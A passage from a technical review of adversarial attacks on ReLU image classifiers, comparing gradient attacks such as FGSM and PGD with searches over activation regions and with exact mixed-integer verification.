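| CIFAR-10 | DiffAI | 1.67 | 3.37 |

In five of the six networks, the FGSM lines crossed more boundaries than the random ones. The effect was weaker on MNIST. In the normal MNIST network, the lower quartile of the ratio was 0.99, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM line crossed no more boundaries than the random one.

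Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial examples lie in "unusually non-linear directions". But we should expect some extra crossings, since FGSM picks its direction to change the output, and the input affects the output through the units. On a linear function of 3,072 inputs with weights of equal size, an FGSM step changes the output roughly 55 times as much as a typical random step of the same length. If a trained network behaves even roughly like this, a 1.78-fold increase in crossings is small, and the FGSM line would have far fewer crossings per unit of output change than the random line.

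Sotoudeh and Thakur also conclude that robust training leaves up to five times fewer pieces. This figure matches the upper quartile for DiffAI on CIFAR-10 (4.94), where the median is 3.37. Adversarial training with PGD had a much smaller effect on CIFAR-10 and the opposite effect on MNIST, where it produced about 14 per cent more pieces than normal training on FGSM lines and 25 per cent more on random lines. The large reduction is therefore specific to DiffAI, probably because DiffAI's bounds become loose wherever a unit can switch, so training favors units that keep one state over the whole allowed set. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or something else causes both.

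Hanin and Rolnick proposed the typical distance to the nearest boundary as a lower bound for the typical distance to an adversarial example, because two inputs in the same region are unlikely to be classified differently. The boundary counts along the FGSM lines are consistent with this bound, but the bound is very loose because many boundaries lie between an image and its adversarial copy.

Zhu and colleagues found that boundaries also tended to move away from the training images during training. They tracked their upper bound on the number of regions in a ball while small networks learned to distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in images of 6 by 6 pixels. Over 20 passes through the training data, the number of training images whose ball of radius 0.4 lay within a single region almost always grew until training converged. Yet balls around training images still tended to have higher bounds than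 balls around arbitrary points. They chose a small radius to keep the bound tight, so these results describe the immediate surroundings of an image and not the distance to an adversarial example.

### How much the gradient changes on the way

A count of pieces gives the same weight to a boundary that reverses the gradient and one that hardly affects it. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* raises this objection to all measures based on region density. Sotoudeh and Thakur also recognised that the linear explanation of adversarial examples requires only a reasonably constant gradient, not a single region. They therefore compared the gradient at each image with the gradient in every piece on the way to its FGSM copy, and averaged the differences, weighted by the length of each piece. The mean difference over all the images they tested was more than 250 per cent.

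If the 250 per cent figure is the length of the difference divided by the length of the starting gradient, the gradient must have grown longer, because a complete reversal at constant length would give a difference of only 200 per cent. A difference of 250 per cent requires the gradient's length along the way to average at least 1.5 times its starting length.

Region crossings can lengthen a gradient, but so can the loss function. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the starting gradient as the one FGSM uses, and FGSM normally uses the gradient of the classification loss. For two classes and a margin $m$, the usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient has length

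$$\frac{\|\nabla m\|}{1+e^{m}}.$$

In a perfectly linear classifier, $\nabla m$ never changes. If such a classifier starts with 93 per cent confidence in the correct class, the factor in front of $\|\nabla m\|$ is 0.068 at the start and 0.5 where the classes tie. Its average over the distance between those two points is 0.24, or 3.5 times the starting value, so a network with no boundaries would show a mean change of 250 per cent. The measurement therefore provides little evidence about regions if it used the loss, but strong evidence that the gradient changes a great deal if it used the class scores.

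The average also gives extra weight to images with a very small starting gradient, because their relative change can be very large. A median would have been less sensitive to these images.

Sotoudeh and Thakur chose lines that ended in a misclassified image, so the FGSM step succeeded on all of them, regardless of how the gradient changed. The measurement therefore can't show that a changing gradient makes a one-step attack fail. Showing that would also require lines on which FGSM failed.

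### What the attribution test adds

Another experiment by Sotoudeh and Thakur seems to show much steadier slopes. It concerns integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each input value contributes to a network's output $F$. The method follows a straight line from a baseline $x'$, here a black image, to the image $x$. It assigns to input $i$ the amount

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

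ExactLine can compute the integral exactly because the gradient is constant on each piece, so the integral becomes a sum. The usual approximation averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how many points this approximation needed to come within 5 per cent of the exact result for three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They excluded images that needed more than 1,000 points.

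| Network | Pieces on the line | Samples needed | Pieces per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 19 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 24 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 52 |

One sampled gradient could therefore represent 19 to 52 pieces. The large network had more than five times as many pieces as the small one but needed only twice as many samples, probably because most crossings barely change the slope.

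But averaging could produce the same result. If each sampled gradient differed from the mean by an independent random amount, the error would shrink with the square root of the number of samples. Individual gradients could then differ from the mean by about 60 per cent with 137 samples, or about 80 per cent with 269, and still give a 5 per cent error. An FGSM step uses only one gradient, at one end of the line, so it can't benefit from this averaging as an attribution can.

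The amounts assigned to all inputs should add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, so a common practice is to add samples until they roughly do. In the same experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the individual amounts then still had a mean relative error of 24 to 45 per cent, depending on the network. The sum depends only on the slope along the line, so samples can capture that slope fairly well and still be wrong about the separate components of the gradient, which determine the individual amounts. Similarly, in the random networks of the last section, most of the change in the gradient is perpendicular to the step and does not affect the output. This helps a search by gradient steps, because the linearisation error depends only on the slope along the step.

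The line from a black image to a photograph is also far longer than an adversarial perturbation, and its direction is unrelated to any attack. The test shows how finely a network's slopes vary along this line, but not how they vary along the FGSM direction.

### Gradient change in large robust networks

Melamed and colleagues measured gradient change on two much larger models, both trained to resist attacks. One is a Swin-L model for ImageNet, with 150,528 input values. The other is a wide residual network, WRN-28-10, for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes with 3,072 input values each. From each test image they moved to a perturbed copy in 100 equal sub-steps. No input value could change by more than 4/255 on ImageNet or 8/255 on CIFAR-100. If $v_i$ is the displacement after $i$ sub-steps, their main measure is

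$$\alpha=\frac{\|\nabla N(x)-\nabla N(x+v_i)\|}{\|\nabla N(x)\|}.$$

They also computed the change between neighbouring sub-steps, divided by the same starting length.

In random directions, both measures were very small and varied little between images. In the gradient direction, the change between neighbouring sub-steps was still very small, but $\alpha$ grew as the deviations accumulated, and it varied more between images. Melamed and colleagues take this as evidence that networks are almost linear at the mesoscopic scale.

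Small gradient changes between neighbouring regions are weak evidence that the starting gradient is still useful at the end of the whole displacement. One hundred changes of 1 per cent add up to about 10 per cent if their directions are random and to 100 per cent if they all point the same way. Whether the starting gradient is still useful at the end depends only on $\alpha$ for the whole displacement.

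The random perturbation changed every input value by the full limit, while the gradient perturbation kept the gradient's proportions, so only its largest component reached the limit. If the components are normally distributed, the gradient step's Euclidean length is about a quarter of the random step's on CIFAR-100 and about a fifth on ImageNet. The gradient therefore changed more in the adversarial direction even though the input moved a much shorter distance. An FGSM step, which changes every value by the full limit, could change the gradient even more.

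Melamed and colleagues also point out that the average $\alpha$ was nearly the same for both models, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many values. They take this as support for near-linearity, because a larger dimension should not increase $\alpha$. But when the limit on the change to each value is fixed, the step gets longer as the dimension grows, in proportion to the length of the input. In the random one-hidden-layer network of the last section, a share $\theta/\pi$ of the units switches when the two inputs are at an angle $\theta$, and half of all units are active, so $\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{2\theta/\pi}$. A random step of 3 per cent of the input's length therefore gives an $\alpha$ of about 14 per cent in any dimension. Equal values of $\alpha$ are compatible with the theory but don't test its prediction that $\alpha$ shrinks as the dimension grows if the step length stays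 fixed. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and limit, any of which could hide an effect of dimension.

Melamed and colleagues plotted the class scores of individual images on the way to an adversarial example, next to the linear prediction from the starting point. The true scores closely resembled the predicted ones, though they were not straight lines. They looked less linear for an image on which AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, had failed. Melamed and colleagues suspect that the network is less linear around images that are hard to attack, and that these images cause the large variation in $\alpha$. If so, the average describes images that are easy to attack better than those on which a gradient attack is most likely to fail.

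It is also doubtful that these measurements concern ReLU regions. Melamed and colleagues do not state which activations the two models use. Swin models are transformers that normally use the smooth GELU, and their attention layers would not be piecewise linear even with ReLUs. Wide residual networks can use ReLUs or smooth functions such as SiLU. A network with smooth activations has no region boundaries, and its gradient changes little over a short enough sub-step. The results are evidence about how far a gradient remains valid in large robust models, but not about the effect of crossing regions.

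### Gradients along a PGD attack

The more recent *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) does use a piecewise-linear network, a small convolutional one with ReLUs and max-pooling, and records complete PGD attacks on it. The images were 784-pixel grey-scale pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. One version of the network was trained normally and two were trained adversarially, with limits of 0.1 and 0.2 on the change to each pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For each version, Durgule attacked 3,000 correctly classified images from a random starting point, with 20 sign steps. In the main analysis, the attack's limit was 0.1 and each step changed every pixel by 0.025.

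The measure was the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at successive steps. It is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction, 0 if the new gradient is perpendicular to the old one, and $-1$ if the gradient reverses. It doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, so it stays at 1 if the loss only becomes steeper.

At the first step, the network trained with a limit of 0.1 had a mean similarity of 0.758 (standard deviation 0.208), and its similarity stayed high throughout the attack. The network trained with a limit of 0.2 started at only 0.198 (standard deviation 0.300) and became steadier later. The normally trained network started with moderate similarity, which then declined.

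A similarity of 0.758 corresponds to a turn of about 41 degrees, and one of 0.198 to about 79 degrees. If the gradient keeps its length, these are changes of 70 and 127 per cent on the scale that Melamed and colleagues use. A single step of 0.025 caused these changes, and it was smaller than the 8/255 (about 0.031) in their CIFAR-100 test. If the similarities in the network trained at 0.2 are roughly normally distributed, they are negative for about a quarter of the images, which means that the new gradient partly opposes the old one, as it does when descent zigzags across a valley.

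Even so, the average loss rose during the early steps for all three networks and then levelled off. The first step alone made the normally trained network misclassify many images. A step can thus still raise the loss even when the gradient becomes much less accurate along the way.

The network with the steadier gradient was less accurate under attack. Under a stronger version of the attack with three random starts, the network trained at 0.1 classified 73.0 per cent of test images correctly at a limit of 0.1 and 8.4 per cent at a limit of 0.2. The network trained at 0.2, whose gradient was much less steady, reached 75.3 and 68.2 per cent. Durgule concludes that gradient similarity describes the course of an attack but does not measure robustness. The unsteady gradient may also have made PGD less effective against the network trained at 0.2, in which case its true accuracy under attack is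 lower. Durgule did not test that network with AutoAttack, which would have helped to rule this out.

The study covers one small architecture and one dataset. Durgule did not count boundaries, so the ReLUs, max-pooling and the loss itself could each have contributed to the turning of the gradient. With ten classes, the loss gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of nine margins, and the weights shift towards the rival class that is gaining, so the loss gradient can change direction even inside one region.

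### Why the results differ

The number of pieces explains little of the conflict between the studies, because the theorems and the attribution test both suggest that many more crossings need not mean a much larger error. The conflict is about how much the gradient changes, and the studies differ in at least four ways relevant to that question.

The studies also differ in the quantity whose gradient they take. Loss gradients grow as a classifier loses confidence, which may account for much of the 250 per cent that Sotoudeh and Thakur found. This growth can't explain the change in gradient direction that Durgule observed, although shifts in the loss's weighting of the classes may contribute to it. Melamed and colleagues define their measure on the network's output, where neither effect arises.

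The scaled gradient step in Melamed and colleagues' test is much shorter than a sign step with the same limit, and this difference alone may explain their smaller gradient changes.

Both of their models also had robust training, so their results may not hold for normally trained networks. Robust training doesn't guarantee a steady gradient, as the network that Durgule trained at 0.2 shows. If their models have smooth activations, each unit's slope changes gradually rather than abruptly as in the two studies of ReLU networks.

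A direct comparison would measure the linearisation error of the margin over a full FGSM step for both successful and failed attacks. ExactLine could compute this error for a ReLU network using the sum given earlier, but Sotoudeh and Thakur instead report the change in the whole gradient, including the part perpendicular to the step. That part doesn't affect where the current step ends, but it does affect the next PGD step, which follows the new gradient.

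## Attacks that search over activation patterns

A gradient attack changes the activation pattern only as a by-product of moving the input. Other attacks fix a pattern first and then search for the best input that has it. Finding the nearest adversarial example with a given pattern is a convex problem that standard software can solve exactly, so the hard part is deciding which patterns to try.

### Only the starting region

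*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) tried only the activation pattern of the original image. Its linear program minimises the largest change to any pixel while keeping the image in the same activation region and giving a rival class the highest score. The rival was always the class with the second-highest score on the original image. Few of the program's inequalities affect the solution, so the solver started without them and added only those that its current answer violated. This cut the time per image from over two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

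A closer adversarial example may lie in another region, so the linear program can overestimate the distance to the nearest one but never underestimate it. It still found more adversarial examples than two gradient attacks did. The test used LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, and limited the change to each pixel to 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. The linear program succeeded on 7.15 per cent of the test images. The L-BFGS attack, which minimises a weighted sum of the loss and the size of the perturbation, succeeded on 1.32 per cent. FGSM with a full step of 20 succeeded on one of 10,000 test images.

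If the whole box of allowed images lay in the starting region, FGSM on the margin would succeed wherever the linear program does. FGSM failed on about 700 images where the linear program succeeded, which suggests that the full step left the region and did not change the margin as the gradient predicted. However, FGSM normally uses the classification loss, whose gradient mixes the margins against all other classes and can round to zero when the network is very confident. FGSM's single success is also suspiciously low, because the network misclassified 92 test images without any attack and so probably classified others correctly by only a small margin. The FGSM test may have been faulty. L-BFGS was also at a disadvantage, because the gradient of the largest pixel change involves only the pixel that has changed most.

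Even a small region can contain an adversarial example. An image has hundreds or thousands of directions, and a region that is thin along the gradient can still extend far in others. The linear program can move along the region's boundaries, whereas a gradient step crosses them. On a deeper network for CIFAR-10, Bastani and colleagues found adversarial examples inside the starting region for 61.5 per cent of test images, with an average change of only 2.82 out of 255.

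They also trained LeNet further on the adversarial examples from each attack. After two rounds with L-BFGS examples, the success rate of L-BFGS fell from 1.32 to 0.99 per cent, but the linear program's rate fell only from 7.15 to 6.97 per cent. Two rounds with examples from the linear program reduced its own rate to 5.03 per cent and the L-BFGS rate to 1.12 per cent. A network can thus learn to resist one attack without becoming much more robust, so measuring its robustness with the attack used to train it can overstate the improvement.

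### Random regions near the image

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, extended the search to other regions. They looked for the shortest perturbation in Euclidean length. For a region with affine map $Vz+a$, original image $x$, predicted class $c$ and rival class $l$, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad (V_l-V_c)\cdot(x+\delta)+a_l-a_c\ge0,$$

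with $x+\delta$ inside both the region and the permitted range of pixel values. This is a convex quadratic program. It has no solution if the network never prefers class $l$ to class $c$ in that region.

When a solution exists, it usually lies on the edge of the region, and the natural next move is to solve the same problem in the neighbouring region. Croce and Hein explain why this does not work in practice. Several units typically have pre-activation zero at the solution, so there is no single neighbour. With 20 such units, more than a million other regions may meet there. All of them may also contain only worse solutions, and the search would then need some other way to continue. (The small mixed-integer programs of Perakis and Tsiourvas deal with the same kind of corner.)

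Their attack picks regions at random instead. It starts from the result of DeepFool, a fast attack that repeatedly steps to where the current linear prediction would change the class. Their attack then solves the quadratic program in the region of the original image, draws random points near the adversarial examples found so far, and solves the program in each point's region. Some points are near the best example, and others are near examples up to 1.5 times as far from the original image, so that the search does not concentrate on one area too early. Each point's distance from the centre of the ball it is drawn from is uniformly distributed, because points spread evenly over a high-dimensional ball would nearly all lie close to its surface. With the published settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

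An exact solver could find the smallest adversarial perturbation for 50 images on two very small MNIST networks. The table gives the length of each attack's perturbation divided by that minimum, as a mean with the worst case in brackets.

| Attack | One layer of 50 units | Layers of 50 and 15 units |
|---|---|---|
| Random regions | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.027 (1.455) | 1.069 (1.452) |
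| L-BFGS | 1.275 (2.294) | 1.018 (1.346) |
| DeepFool | 1.123 (1.606) | 1.143 (1.595) |

The random-region attack found the optimum every time, in about two seconds or less per image, while the exact solver took more than 1,000 seconds. The Carlini–Wagner attack, then widely considered the best, uses many gradient steps to minimise perturbation length together with a penalty for not changing the class. On the one-layer network, it came close to the optimum for about 70 per cent of the images and was noticeably worse for the rest.

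Croce and Hein then tested 18 larger networks, with 1, 5 or 10 layers of 1,024 units, on three datasets, with and without adversarial training. They gave the Carlini–Wagner attack 20 restarts and 10,000 iterations. Its perturbations were still longer on average than the region attack's in 16 of the 18 networks, by 1.3 to 9.0 per cent. One of the other two was an adversarially trained MNIST network with ten layers. The averages for that network were almost equal, but the Carlini–Wagner attack found no adversarial example for 61 of 500 images, while the region attack found one for every image.

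A well-resourced gradient attack therefore finds perturbations that are only a few per cent longer on average than those from the region search, but the difference can be large in either direction for individual images. In one network, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation for some image was five times as long as the region search's, and in another network it was barely a quarter as long. The advantage of the region search also tended to shrink with depth. On CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial training, it found the shorter perturbation for 98.3 per cent of images with one layer and 86.4 per cent with ten. On the corresponding MNIST networks, the share fell from 94.4 to 47.8 per cent. The search visits a fixed number of regions, which cover less of a network with 10,240 units, and for the deeper networks it considered only one rival class.

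Croce and Hein reran the region attack on 79 images where Carlini–Wagner had beaten it by more than 5 per cent, to see whether the search was stuck or needed more time. After seven runs, each starting from the previous result, the region attack had overtaken Carlini–Wagner on 24 of the images. Searching more regions clearly improves the results, but slowly.

The first version handled only fully connected networks. The software package *linear region attack* searches the regions of a ten-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and its developers suggest checking around 400 regions. Such a search computes the affine maps from the weights without relying on the gradient of the loss, so it also bypasses some defences that work by making this gradient useless.

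### Visiting every region

A random search cannot show that no adversarial example exists. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that visits every region within a given set of inputs. From the current region, it reverses one unit's inequality at a time and uses a linear program to check whether any input satisfies the resulting set of inequalities. If one does, the algorithm adds that region to a queue. In a network with several layers, it first traverses the first layer's regions and then subdivides each one.

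In each region, the algorithm solves the same kind of convex problem that Croce and Hein solve. Whenever it finds a closer adversarial example, it shrinks the set it still has to search, and its final answer is exact.

The method becomes impractical when many units can switch within the allowed set, because each one can double the number of patterns to check. Xu and colleagues tested it on collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and only five inputs, and on an MNIST network with 60 units. When each pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could change by at most 0.01, the MNIST network was not robust for 11 of 50 images. With a limit of 0.05, the starting region often contained an adversarial example, but for some images the search passed through more than 10,000 regions before finding one. Tests of robust MNIST networks use much larger limits, often on networks with thousands of units.

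### Giving the pattern its own variables

The methods above solve a separate optimisation problem in each region. Yu and Gao instead try to keep the speed of gradient steps. Their method, activation-descent regularisation (ADR-GD), treats the input and the activation pattern as separate variables and updates both by gradient steps.

These attacks first treat the ones and zeros in the $D$ matrices as free variables $\nu_j$, one for each hidden unit, which turns the network into a function $\hat f(x,\nu)$. If every $\nu_j$ matches the true state of its unit, then $\hat f(x,\nu)=f(x)$. Otherwise, $\hat f(x,\nu)$ is the value at $x$ of another pattern's affine map.

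To raise the output, Yu and Gao's rule turns off active units whose activation lowers the output and turns on inactive units whose activation would raise it. The rule depends on the slope from the unit to the output, the same slope that determined whether a crossing helped or harmed in the formula for the linearisation error.

Gradient steps cannot change a variable that is either 0 or 1. Yu and Gao therefore replace $\nu_j$ by $s(\eta_j)$, where $\eta_j$ can take any value from 0 to 1 and

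$$s(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\eta-1/2)}}.$$

They call the result the sigmoid-surrogate network. With $\alpha=2000$, $s$ is nearly a step function, rising from 0.007 to 0.993 as $\eta$ goes from 0.4975 to 0.5025. A smaller $\alpha$ fits the ReLU less well. On small random networks, $\alpha=20$ led to an average maximum of 25.84, compared with 40.58 for plain gradient ascent and 43.95 for $\alpha=2000$. But when $\alpha$ is large, the objective has almost no gradient with respect to $\eta_j$ unless $\eta_j$ is very close to one half. The implementation rescales gradients, which helps as long as they are not exactly zero.

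On its own, this would let the pattern drift away from the input. A penalty ties the two together. For a unit with true pre-activation $z_j$, it is

$$\left[\frac{z_j}{\|p_j\|}\Bigl[\tfrac12-\eta_j\Bigr]_+\right]_+ +\left[-\frac{z_j}{\|p_j\|}\Bigl[\eta_j-\tfrac12\Bigr]_+\right]_+,$$

where $[u]_+=\max(0,u)$ and $p_j$ is the gradient of the unit's pre-activation in the surrogate network. The first part is positive only if the unit is active but $\eta_j$ marks it as off, and the second only in the opposite case. Dividing by $\|p_j\|$ turns the pre-activation into an estimate of the distance to the unit's boundary. Without this normalisation, layers with large pre-activations would dominate the penalty.

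The full objective to minimise is minus the surrogate's value plus $\beta$ times the sum of all penalties. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The input moves along its gradient, which has two parts. One improves the objective as if the chosen pattern applied, and the other pushes the input towards the boundaries of units whose true state differs from the chosen one.
2. The pattern variables move towards better values of the objective, while the penalty pulls them back towards the true pattern. Units close to their boundary feel little of this pull. If the gradient for a layer becomes very small, the method adds random noise to that layer's variables.
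3. The weight $\beta$ grows while input and pattern disagree, and shrinks when they agree.

### A one-dimensional example

Yu and Gao illustrate the idea by maximising a function of one input with four linear pieces. Gradient ascent gets stuck at a nearby peak. Their method extends the affine maps of the other pieces to the current input and compares the values. The map $f_1$ gives the highest value there, so its pattern becomes the target. The penalty pulls the input into the region where $f_1$ applies.

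The following function makes the steps concrete:

$$f(x)=1+x-2\max(0,x)+6\max(0,x-1)-6\max(0,x-2).$$

The network's output has a peak of height 1 at $x=0$, a valley of height 0 at $x=1$ and a peak of height 5 at $x=2$. From $x=0.1$, gradient ascent moves towards the lower peak. The linear maps of the four pieces, extended to $x=0.1$, have the values 1.1, 0.9, $-4.5$ and 6.9. The largest value belongs to the piece beyond $x=2$, so that piece becomes the target. All three units are on in the target pattern, but the second and third are off at $x=0.1$, so the penalty pushes the input to the right. The objective pushes it to the left, because the target piece slopes downwards. If both $\eta_j$ are 1, the penalty is stronger once $\beta$ exceeds 1, and the input then crosses the valley and ends up near the higher peak.

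However, the function does not reach the extended value anywhere near the target. Suppose the second peak had a height of only 0.5 and the function then fell with slope $-5$. The last map would have the value 10 at $x=0.1$, and the same comparison would move the input away from the higher peak to the lower one.

The algorithm also has one variable for each unit rather than for each piece. At $x=0.1$, $\hat f$ is highest, at 12.5, for the pattern with only the third unit on. No input has this pattern, because the third unit is on only when $x>2$, where the other two are also on.

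The pattern variables can also move in the wrong direction. The second unit, with weight 6, leads to the higher peak, and Yu and Gao's rule correctly turns it on. But the derivative of $\hat f$ with respect to its variable is $6\cdot(-0.9)=-5.4$, so following the derivative would leave the unit off. The rule avoids this by dividing the derivative by the pre-activation. The proof that the surrogate's gradient agrees with the rule includes the same division, but the chain rule does not produce it. Unless the implementation also divides by the pre-activation, the gradient has the wrong sign for inactive units, and the theoretical argument covers only the active ones.

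### What ADR-GD gained over PGD

Yu and Gao compared ADR-GD with FGSM and PGD on small convolutional networks for MNIST, VGG19 for CIFAR-10 and a wide residual network for ImageNet. The perturbation limits were 0.2, 8/255 and 2/255, respectively. ADR-GD had the highest success rate and loss throughout, but PGD did about as well on normally trained networks.

The difference was much larger on adversarially trained networks. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced PGD's success rate from 96.78 to 4.92 per cent, while ADR-GD succeeded on 27.93 per cent of the images. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 23 per cent of the images.

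Each ADR-GD iteration took about 17 times as long as a PGD iteration on MNIST, 13 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 6 times as long on ImageNet. The ratio was lowest on ImageNet partly because Yu and Gao used pattern variables only for the last layer there. They treated the earlier layers as an ordinary gradient attack does, so the ImageNet result is only a limited test of searching over patterns.

In attacks on trained networks that play the game CoinRun, ADR-GD with a limit of 3/255 lowered the score about as much as PGD with a limit of 5/255. In another experiment, reinforcement-learning agents whose actions were refined with ADR-GD during training earned higher rewards than agents whose actions were not refined. The experiment didn't test refinement with plain gradient steps, so it doesn't show whether they would have helped just as much.

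### How strong the PGD baseline was

The comparison does not establish that region crossings explain the MNIST result. The appendix lists the iteration count, step sizes and noise settings for ADR-GD, but none for PGD. Yu and Gao say only that they let PGD run long enough to converge. They mention no random restarts, and more iterations do not help once a run has settled at a poor local optimum. For example, on one of the MNIST images they show, PGD raised the loss from 0.003 to 0.021, which leaves the network about 98 per cent confident in the right answer, whereas ADR-GD raised it to 22.03 within the same limit.

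The comparison also depends on running time. On MNIST, ADR-GD ran for 250 iterations, and at the reported speeds PGD could have taken about 4,300 steps in that time, enough for 43 restarts of 100 steps each. Both attacks used cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. An attack on the margin might also have done better.

The adversarially trained networks had learned from FGSM or PGD examples, so they may have become resistant to PGD in particular, as LeNet did to L-BFGS in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues. PGD would then really be failing, but not necessarily because its steps cross region boundaries.

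Comparing success rates at a fixed distance limit can also make a modest difference between attacks look large. Suppose that the distances at which PGD first succeeds are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the limit. An attack that succeeds at distances shorter by about 11 per cent of the limit would then raise the success rate from 4.92 to 27.93 per cent. That reduction in distance is not far from the few per cent that Croce and Hein gained over a gradient attack with 20 restarts, although they measured Euclidean distance on different networks.

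### Which parts of the method matter

Yu and Gao's ablation gives better evidence about the mechanism. They removed one part of the method at a time and maximised the output of random networks over a box. The table shows the average value reached.

| Method | 10 inputs, 2 layers of 64 | 10 inputs, 3 layers of 500 | 128 inputs, 3 layers of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40.58 | 3,873.76 | 35,807.10 |
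| ADR-GD | 43.95 | 4,047.99 | 37,672.04 |
| Objective does not move the pattern | 43.33 | 3,914.25 | 36,609.58 |
| Penalty does not move the input | 43.74 | 3,940.10 | 36,822.27 |
| No normalisation | 43.90 | 3,995.62 | 36,064.52 |
| No noise on the pattern | 43.13 | 3,882.18 | 36,036.73 |

The full method beat gradient ascent by 4.5 to 8.3 per cent. On the smallest network, it kept most of this gain whichever part was removed. It kept 82 per cent of the gain even when the objective no longer affected the pattern variables, and so the method no longer chose patterns for their value.

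On the two larger networks every part mattered, and the noise mattered most. Without it, 95 per cent of the gain disappeared on the second network and 88 per cent on the third. Perturbed gradient descent, which adds noise to the input instead, brought only a limited improvement. The results support the idea that random changes to the pattern help a search escape local optima. They give weaker support to the idea that the gradient identifies the right pattern. The table contains averages without any measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

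Yu and Gao did not compare ADR-GD with the random-region attack or AutoAttack. They cite *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, which describes an earlier attack that searches activation patterns systematically, but they did not test against that attack either. No one seems to have independently replicated the MNIST result, and Tong and colleagues did not include ADR-GD when they compared search methods on random networks in December 2025.

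## How many adversarial examples gradient attacks miss

One attack may beat another only because the weaker one had poor settings. An exact solver gives a fixed standard, because for each image it either finds an adversarial example within the perturbation limit or proves that none exists. If crossing activation regions often makes gradient search fail, PGD should miss many of the examples that a solver can find.

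### Which units need a binary variable

The mixed-integer program described earlier has one binary variable per ReLU, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) removed most of these variables before solving by computing a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$ on each pre-activation over the allowed set. If $\ell\ge0$, the unit outputs its pre-activation for every allowed input. If $u\le0$, it outputs zero for every allowed input. In both cases the unit is stable and needs no binary variable.

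A unit with pre-activation $x_1-x_2+0.3$ has the value 0.3 at the input $(0.5,0.5)$. If each coordinate may change by up to 0.1, the pre-activation stays between 0.1 and 0.5, so the unit is stable. With a limit of 0.2, it ranges from $-0.1$ to 0.7, so the unit is unstable and the solver has to consider both states. Only unstable units add to the number of activation patterns the solver has to consider.

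Tjeng and colleagues started with interval arithmetic, which adds up the most that each incoming value could contribute. Where that didn't settle whether a unit was active, they solved linear programs, which take longer but give tighter bounds. They also used the bounds to rule out any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest. This approach depends on the set of allowed inputs being small. When they computed the bounds for arbitrary images, the average time for the main problem on one MNIST network rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

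In one convolutional network with 48,064 ReLUs, only 312 were unstable on average when each pixel could change by 0.1. Training affects verification time more than size does. Two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image to verify. The faster network had 121 unstable units after certified training, which minimises a guaranteed upper bound on the worst loss within the limit. The other was trained on PGD examples and had 546 unstable units.

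### PGD against the exact answer

The adversarial error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some allowed change. A range in the table means that the solver ran out of time on some images, so only bounds on the error are known. The last column, calculated from the others, is PGD's miss rate on images that the network classifies correctly when unchanged but that have an adversarial example.

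| Network and training | Limit | Unstable units | Error without attack (%) | PGD error (%) | Exact error (%) | Missed by PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 121 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 11 |
| Same design | 0.2 | 116 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 18 |
| Same design | 0.3 | 151 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 21 |
| Same design | 0.4 | 173 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 43 |
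| MNIST, two layers of 200, PGD | 0.1 | 55 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 12 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 312 | 1.19 | 2.62 | 2.73–2.74 | 7–8 |
| Same design | 0.3 | 576 | 11.16 | 19.70 | 24.12–24.19 | 34 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 0.1 | 546 | 0.96 | 4.10 | 4.21–7.21 | 3–50 |
| MNIST, one layer of 500, certified | 0.1 | 298 | 4.18 | 11.51 | 14.36–30.81 | 28–72 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 371 | 39.14 | 48.23 | 49.84–50.20 | 15–18 |
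| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 1,906 | 72.93 | 76.52 | 77.29–77.60 | 18–23 |

PGD missed between 11 and 43 per cent of the vulnerable images in the five rows with exact answers. The widest possible gap in the table is 19.3 percentage points, which is smaller than the 23-point lead over PGD that Yu and Gao reported on MNIST. Their networks were different, but the comparison adds to the doubts about their PGD baseline.

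The number of unstable units limits how many activation patterns a search could encounter, but it does not reliably predict how often PGD fails. Between the first two rows, the number of unstable units falls slightly, while the share of adversarial examples that PGD misses rises from 11 to 18 per cent. The large MNIST network at 0.1 has more unstable units than any of the four small certified networks, but PGD misses a smaller share on it.

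An image's distance to its nearest adversarial example is a better guide to whether PGD will succeed. In a separate analysis of the four small certified MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD from a single random starting point and sorted the vulnerable images by this distance. PGD was very successful when the distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the perturbation limit.

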